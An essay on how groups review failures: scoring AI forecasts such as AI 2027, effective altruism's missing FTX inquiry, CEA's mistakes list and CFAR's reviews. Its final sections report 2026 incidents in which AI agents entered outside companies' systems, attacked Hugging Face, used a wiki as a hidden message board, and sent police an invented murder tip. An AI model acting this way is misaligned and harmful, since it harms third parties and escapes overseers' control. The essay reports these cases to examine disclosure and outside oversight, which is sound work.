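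Alexander draws a more general lesson, that arguments from a tiny chance of an enormous gain sometimes work. He concedes that they fail almost every time, but only one has to succeed. Someone who replied to the autopsy asked what habit of thought would have picked bitcoin without also picking many losers. If each bet had a 0.05% chance of winning, someone could make a thousand of them and still have about a 60% chance of never winning. Making such bets can be profitable on average, but only if each one takes little time as well as little money. Alexander acknowledges that bitcoin's rise doesn't vindicate Gwern's reasoning. Gwern expected a price of $10,000 only if bitcoin became the world's currency, which it didn't.

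The case against Alexander is stronger for later years. *Why You Should Consider Buying Bitcoin Right Now* (2015) urged LessWrong readers to look into bitcoin again when it cost just over $200 a coin. In 2016 Alexander's father asked about cryptocurrency, and Alexander told him to buy Ethereum. His father did and made a hundred times his money, but Alexander never got round to buying any. Alexander believed in the investment enough to recommend it to a parent but didn't act on that belief, which would have been a mistake even if Ethereum had become worthless.

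Alexander first concludes that LessWrong users had become better at forming beliefs than at acting on them. As an easy remedy, readers suggested writing simple tutorials for things that are worth doing but tedious to set up.

### How to score a forecast

Soares happened to have a record of one conversation, and Alexander had old forum threads. A forecaster can create a better record by writing down a probability in advance. Soares's "preeeettty surprised" is useful evidence, but nobody can measure how wrong it was because it isn't a probability.

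The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 90% and nine come true. Each success scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and the one failure scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, so the average is 0.09.

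If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and nine happen, the results match the forecasts, but anyone who reviewed only the failure would conclude that the forecaster had been badly overconfident. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so stating one's honest belief gives the best expected score. The ten forecasts at 90% average 0.09, whereas claiming certainty in all ten cases would have given 0.10. The Brier score therefore protects against outcome bias when averaged over enough forecasts.

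### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Some of the best-known AI forecasts don't include probabilities. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story called "What 2026 Looks Like" that described each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo never expected all of it to happen. If a story makes 35 independent claims that each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that they all come true is only about 2.5%.

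A LessWrong user called Jonny graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Unclear or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column is the sum of Jonny's yearly figures. The post gives totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, and elsewhere mentions 33 predictions. A reader who noticed the error wrongly raised the overall total to 37.

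Just over half the predictions were right, which is impressive for a story, though accuracy fell in the third year. Jonny particularly admired the prediction that by 2023 AI companies' revenue would cover training costs within about a year. The worst misses were the predictions that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage.

Jonny did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario. Jonny also had to decide what counted as a prediction, and included "The hype is building" as a claim about 2022, though it is hard to imagine anyone marking it wrong. Jonny rated each item's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient), which lets readers give easy predictions less weight, but those ratings were also one person's opinion.

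In 2026 Kokotajlo went through the story with Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk*. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate" and credits Kokotajlo with foreseeing that companies would stop simply enlarging models and let them work longer before answering. Kokotajlo also predicted that 2024 would bring nothing "substantially bigger" than the year before, which can be judged right or wrong depending on how one reads "substantially". Jonny lists this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models.

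Kokotajlo admits that the predictions about chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge exactly. The largest miss was the prediction that a wave of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological camps. Kokotajlo says he "basically missed this", but later adds that the propaganda might be as widespread as predicted without anyone realising. The story never specified how to measure the propaganda, so the prediction can't be clearly shown to be wrong.

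### AI 2027

The next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), had more numbers. It described AI companies automating their own coding and research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Alexander also wrote the crypto autopsy.

AI Futures Project has done most of the grading of its own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

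Grading the numerical predictions also required judgement. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 would have put progress at 75% of the predicted pace, or 84% using the median. The graders, who had written the scenario themselves, averaged by category instead because they think computing power is less informative about progress than what AI can do. This made their scenario look less accurate, so they are unlikely to have chosen the method to make themselves look good. An error in a graph they had published also affected one result. The length of coding task that AI can handle was growing at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in their original model.

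They graded nine passages in words and did not tally the results. Judging by their comments, six were broadly right, though one of these was already true when they wrote it. One was wrong, since the leading American companies were at most two months apart, not three to nine. The other two are unclear. One was about AI's help with AI research, and AI was helping a lot with coding but less with the rest. The other was a prediction that there would be no more chatbot scandals as extreme as those of 2023–2024 unless users provoked them. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting and partly by itself.

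*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside check, was more favourable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September and called them "substantially vindicated". A reader pointed out that August was only about four months after publication, so a month's delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. In November 2025, the scenario's authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later. Progress could therefore fall behind the scenario and still match their expectations.

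Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90% in August. Part of the change may come from dropping old predictions, including the disappointing coding benchmark. They judged the section on early 2026 very accurate and the one on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. Their largest numerical error concerned how much the public cares about AI. A survey showed no increase, but they felt AI had become more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. In the comments, a reader objected that their impression came from an unusual set of acquaintances. One author agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over the authors' impressions.

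These reviews have directly influenced later forecasts. Kokotajlo moved a forecast for the automation of coding one month earlier, partly because events were moving at about 75% of the pace the scenario predicted. The authors had also become slightly more confident in August, because three forecasting methods gave similar dates.

They were surprised less than three months later, when the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A closely related measure had been well behind in the earlier gradings. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. If METR is right, that forecast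 has a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. However, this score depends on an uncertain estimate, since METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate.

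## Failures reviewed privately, late or not at all

Founders who wrote about their closed projects and forecasters who graded their own scenarios chose to do so. When a failure involves a whole movement, or a company with customers and regulators to worry about, often nobody in particular has to explain it, and the people who know most may have the most to lose by talking. If somebody does investigate, how much anyone else learns depends on who chose the investigator, what question the investigator tried to answer, and who read the findings.

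### FTX

Soares could speak only as an individual. In spring 2024, about 17 months after FTX collapsed, Rob Bensinger asked in *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024) whether it was anyone's paid job to find out how effective altruism as a whole had handled Bankman-Fried. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and the EA Forum, confirmed that nobody had done this or was planning to. So did Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and a former board member of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity.

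Bensinger thought effective altruists could have spread the word about the conflict at Alameda in 2018, even if that alone probably wouldn't have prevented the disaster. He wasn't asking for more guilt. It was no surprise that they had missed the fraud, since plenty of people with money at stake had missed it too.

Effective Ventures had commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz. According to CEA's *Mistakes we've made*, a list on its website, Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the criminal fraud. The published finding doesn't address whether anyone there ignored good reasons to keep their distance from the criminal. Habryka reported seeing documents in which CEA employees said the legal investigation was no help with reflection or reform.

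Someone involved in the movement's early response told Bensinger that the reasons for not holding a wider inquiry were more like "general time constraints" and logistical difficulties outside the leaders' control, and had little to do with protecting reputations. A commenter estimated that an inquiry would take perhaps 100 interviews and a year of one person's time. The commenter added that nobody thought it was their job, and that whoever took it on would have to speak for the whole movement while criticising powerful people in it. Lawyers had probably told many witnesses to say nothing.

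These obstacles are real, but a shortage of time explains the lack of an investigation in the first few months better than in the second year. Habryka had been trying to persuade people for about a year and a half, and had suggested that the organisation behind LessWrong might do the work if others cooperated. The risk that some readers would not accept an investigator from inside the community is a reason to hire one from outside.

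The former board member, Rebecca Kagan, had resigned from Effective Ventures in 2023. She said that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and then shown no interest in reforms or investigations. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, posted in July 2024, presents her statement alongside the public record. Bankman-Fried had sat on CEA's board, had worked there for about two months just before founding Alameda, and had given at least a tenth of the money 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, raised in its first six years. The post reports finding no leader or organisation that had simply laid out the facts of the relationship.

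The author also found press reports that didn't fit what leaders had said. *Time* reported that several people had warned William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, and others about Bankman-Fried's honesty, whereas MacAskill had publicly recalled complaints about bad management and too much risk. The *New Yorker* reported that in July 2022, four months before the collapse, someone warned a private Slack group of leaders that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. A member of the group described "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill didn't recall seeing the warning. By the author's account, no leader had publicly acknowledged the warning in the 20 months since the bankruptcy, except to deny having seen it.

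The author thought it "incredibly unlikely" that any leader knew of the massive fraud or should have anticipated it, and conceded that the missing facts might justify the leaders' behavior. An inquiry could therefore clear people as well as blame them. It could also use confidential evidence that individuals can't publish, a problem that led Soares to shelve a first draft. Bensinger suggested that investigators share some facts privately and publish the broad outline along with many of the details.

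On a podcast in April 2024, MacAskill answered that many individuals had done a great deal of "self-reflection, self-scrutiny" and that much of the leadership had changed. Bensinger had expected several written accounts to compare by then, and didn't accept this as a substitute. The turnover is also ambiguous evidence of reform. CEA's chief executive described the changes on the board as part of "institutional reform", but Kagan, one of those who left, did so because she thought reform was lacking.

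Bensinger's commenters disagreed about what the movement had done wrong. One set out the case against its promotion of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. Another thought that keeping quiet about Bankman-Fried's conduct at early Alameda was a worse error. This commenter thought speaking up probably wouldn't have stopped the fraud, but that staying silent was more clearly wrong at the time. The second view is hard to judge while nobody has established who knew what.

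### The Centre for Effective Altruism's list of mistakes

CEA's list of mistakes doesn't include any that CEA itself made over FTX. CEA is often frank about smaller matters. In 2021 the person responsible for an inbox for conference applicants failed to check it, and nobody noticed for 36 days. Several people now monitor it. In 2016 staff used fake deadlines to promote a conference, which CEA now calls dishonest. Most entries explain how CEA fell short and what it has changed, so they are in effect very short postmortems.

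EA Ventures, an early attempt to fund new projects, doesn't appear on the list. In 2022 an anonymous critic examined CEA's record for a contest that rewarded criticism of effective altruism. According to the critic, EA Ventures gave out little money before closing in 2016, and CEA never reviewed it, although several people asked it to. Two later programmes, EA Grants and Community Building Grants, had similar problems. They had too few staff, missed their announced opening dates, and paid out about $2 million of the roughly $6 million planned for 2018–19.

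CEA acknowledges that it promised several times to publish an assessment of EA Grants and never did, and it says that ongoing assessment "would very likely have produced a more effective programme". It also promised a detailed review of the Pareto Fellowship, a 2016 programme whose interviews had made some applicants deeply uncomfortable, but didn't deliver it and later decided that too much time had passed for it to be worthwhile. CEA says it lacked the staff to evaluate every discontinued project in public and that skipping some evaluations was the right tradeoff. That is hard to reconcile with its view that assessment would very likely have improved EA Grants.

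CEA staff read the critic's drafts. Its leaders replied that they did evaluate some programmes internally, but prioritised informing funders and the board. They also said that the critic, using only public information, had found problems they hadn't known about. This is good evidence for publishing more. To its credit, CEA links to the critique from its list and calls it thorough.

The critic's explanation for the repeated failures is less convincing. By the time EA Ventures closed, CEA had already named spreading its staff too thin as one of its more significant mistakes, and its own list dates the same problem from 2016 to 2020. CEA had correctly identified the problem but kept taking on projects, so it might have learned nothing new from a postmortem of EA Ventures. A postmortem might still have helped outsiders hold CEA accountable. The critic also reports that CEA made real progress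 after 2019, when it had stable management, hired more people and handed some projects to others, even though it still published few evaluations.

CEA last updated the list in January 2024 and marks it "not actively maintained". A reader can't tell whether CEA has made fewer mistakes since then or has only stopped recording them.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops and had about 1,900 guests at its longer programmes. After it stopped running its main workshops in 2020, some of the people around it met for a postmortem weekend. One participant remembered a lot of in-person discussion but no online write-up.

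That recollection came up in the comments on Benjamin Hoffman's post *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025). The post is mainly about a plan to ban a LessWrong user, but Hoffman also complains that the community doesn't stop and rethink after serious failures. For example, when Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that MIRI did not expect to succeed, Hoffman wanted "open-minded postmortem discussion, not just a pivot". Hoffman gave the CFAR weekend no credit, treating time that produces no outwardly visible improvement as only a loss until somebody supplies further evidence. An attendee had told Hoffman that the organisers hadn't invited Hoffman because Hoffman was "not a STEM person", despite Hoffman's master's degree in mathematics and statistics.

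The participant thought Hoffman's standard was fair, but pointed out that MIRI was now much more willing to criticise AI companies openly. Hoffman replied that people learn little from changing their approach unless they investigate why the old one had seemed sensible. The participant assumed that MIRI had done this, and thought it should be judged on whether its new approach worked, regardless of what it had published. Both have a point, because a group can learn from a private review and do better afterwards, but donors and newcomers can't distinguish it from a group that learned nothing from its review.

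Habryka objected to the suggestion that nobody had tried, having spent hundreds of hours, perhaps more than a thousand, reviewing the community's failures or calling for others to do so. Most of the results, though, were scattered through comments. Hoffman wanted explanations that people could evaluate, and didn't think complaints counted. The exchange ended with each saying that the other hadn't engaged with their writing. Even public reviews are of limited use if the people most interested in them can't find or don't read them.

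Three years before, Anna Salamon, who had often been in charge of CFAR, had also tried to explain publicly why it hadn't got further towards an art of rationality that worked on hard problems. She labelled the post, *Comment reply* (2022), "personal guesswork" and mainly blamed incentives. In her account, staff kept a technique if they found it convincing and students liked it and seemed changed by it. They paid too little attention to whether it helped anyone make progress on a problem in the outside world, because checking was slow and unrewarding.

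One example was "internal double crux", a 90-minute exercise in which people argued with themselves about whether AI risk was real. Salamon had designed it to help people reason, but gave it a prominent place largely because it often persuaded them to take AI risk seriously. She once used it with a man she calls "Bob", who had burned out doing AI safety work. He happily went back to the work and burned out again about a year later. Salamon came to suspect that the exercise often helped people talk themselves into things they already had a motive to believe.

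In September 2025 *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced two pilot workshops after about five years of "hibernation". Salamon's *What's going on at CFAR?*, published at the end of that year, partly confirms Hoffman's suspicion of private reviews. When people criticised CFAR in public, Salamon used to feel obliged to change course, refute them, or prevent similar criticism, for instance by "withholding information about our workings". She now wanted outsiders to be able to see what went wrong if CFAR failed again, with "no opaque fizzles".

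Some of the changes are specific enough to check. Instructors work part-time so that they can consider closing CFAR without risking their main income. Salamon has promised to review a list of principles every three months and announce any changes. CFAR also keeps a public list of problems with its workshops.

Based on one full workshop and a small pilot, Salamon says that the old habit of trying to do something "to" guests "looks solved". She cites instructors feeling relaxed and guests praising the activities, which is much like the feedback she blamed in 2022 for misleading CFAR. Such feedback is better evidence here, because guests can report whether they felt pushed around more reliably than whether their reasoning improved, although people who have been persuaded too effectively may not feel pushed.

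Salamon also told potential donors that Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, had spoken strongly against it. Sabien doubted that some of the staff would look after participants properly, but felt unable to give details. Salamon denied that there had been such problems. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can answer or resolve a warning without specifics. Although confidentiality can protect an organisation, it can also leave it under suspicion.

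### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

Companies whose AI agents caused trouble in 2026 had more to review than memories, because they had transcripts of what the agents did. The public still had to wait for most accounts:

| Incident | When it happened | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside company's system | January | Anthropic, 9 September |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | From mid-May, for about two months | Outside researchers and Reuters, by early September |
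| OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face | July | Technical reports by OpenAI and two outside firms, 26 August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic and the police, 9 October |
| Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations during a British government test | By early August | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August; Anthropic's assessment, 23 October |

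Google's good postmortem took only a week, but it was an internal document. A company that publishes its postmortem may need longer, to warn the victims and let them repair their systems first.

OpenAI and two research firms had published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026). But OpenAI had said nothing publicly about DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site that its agents had been using as a private message board, according to Fortune (2026). The agents made more than 15,000 edits. Reuters found that the company had known about the incident for weeks. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it kept quiet because the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

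Similar incidents are worth reporting because they show how often a problem occurs and whether the last fix worked, as Google's second outage did. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and another member of Congress wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

According to CTech, OpenAI also said that the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already recommended what incident reports should include and what records companies should keep for investigators, such as the reasoning an agent writes out as it works, but companies could ignore these recommendations.

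Anthropic disclosed more, but its first review missed an incident. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, the January incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The first search was incomplete partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. But it might not have found the fourth case if it hadn't been preparing to show its records to METR.

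In a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute published the first report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 11 weeks later, alongside an independent report.

A company that writes its own account of an incident also judges how serious it was. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes cases involving real websites, some run by American government agencies, and says these cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

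Philadelphia's police identified themselves the same day. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Claude invented a tip about an unsolved killing while carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police point out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The impact may well have been small, but others besides Anthropic were entitled to judge that.

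*Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect what each company publishes more than how its models behave. The compilers found that many public accounts contained too little information to grade or interpret easily.

### Letting outsiders look

Outside assessors can reduce this problem if they see enough and can publish what they find. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic commissioned METR to investigate the security incidents and gave it wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff broader access, similar to an employee's. Under the terms Anthropic published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other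 evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements cover more organisations than Anthropic's closest arrangement. They may also give OpenAI more influence than Anthropic has over what the assessors examine and when they publish.

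Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. When METR estimated in November how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help others speed up too. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

METR could still publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. It reported in a separate review that month that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Effective Ventures also hired an outside firm, Mintz, and gave it many documents, but the public learned little from Mintz beyond its finding that nobody at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud.
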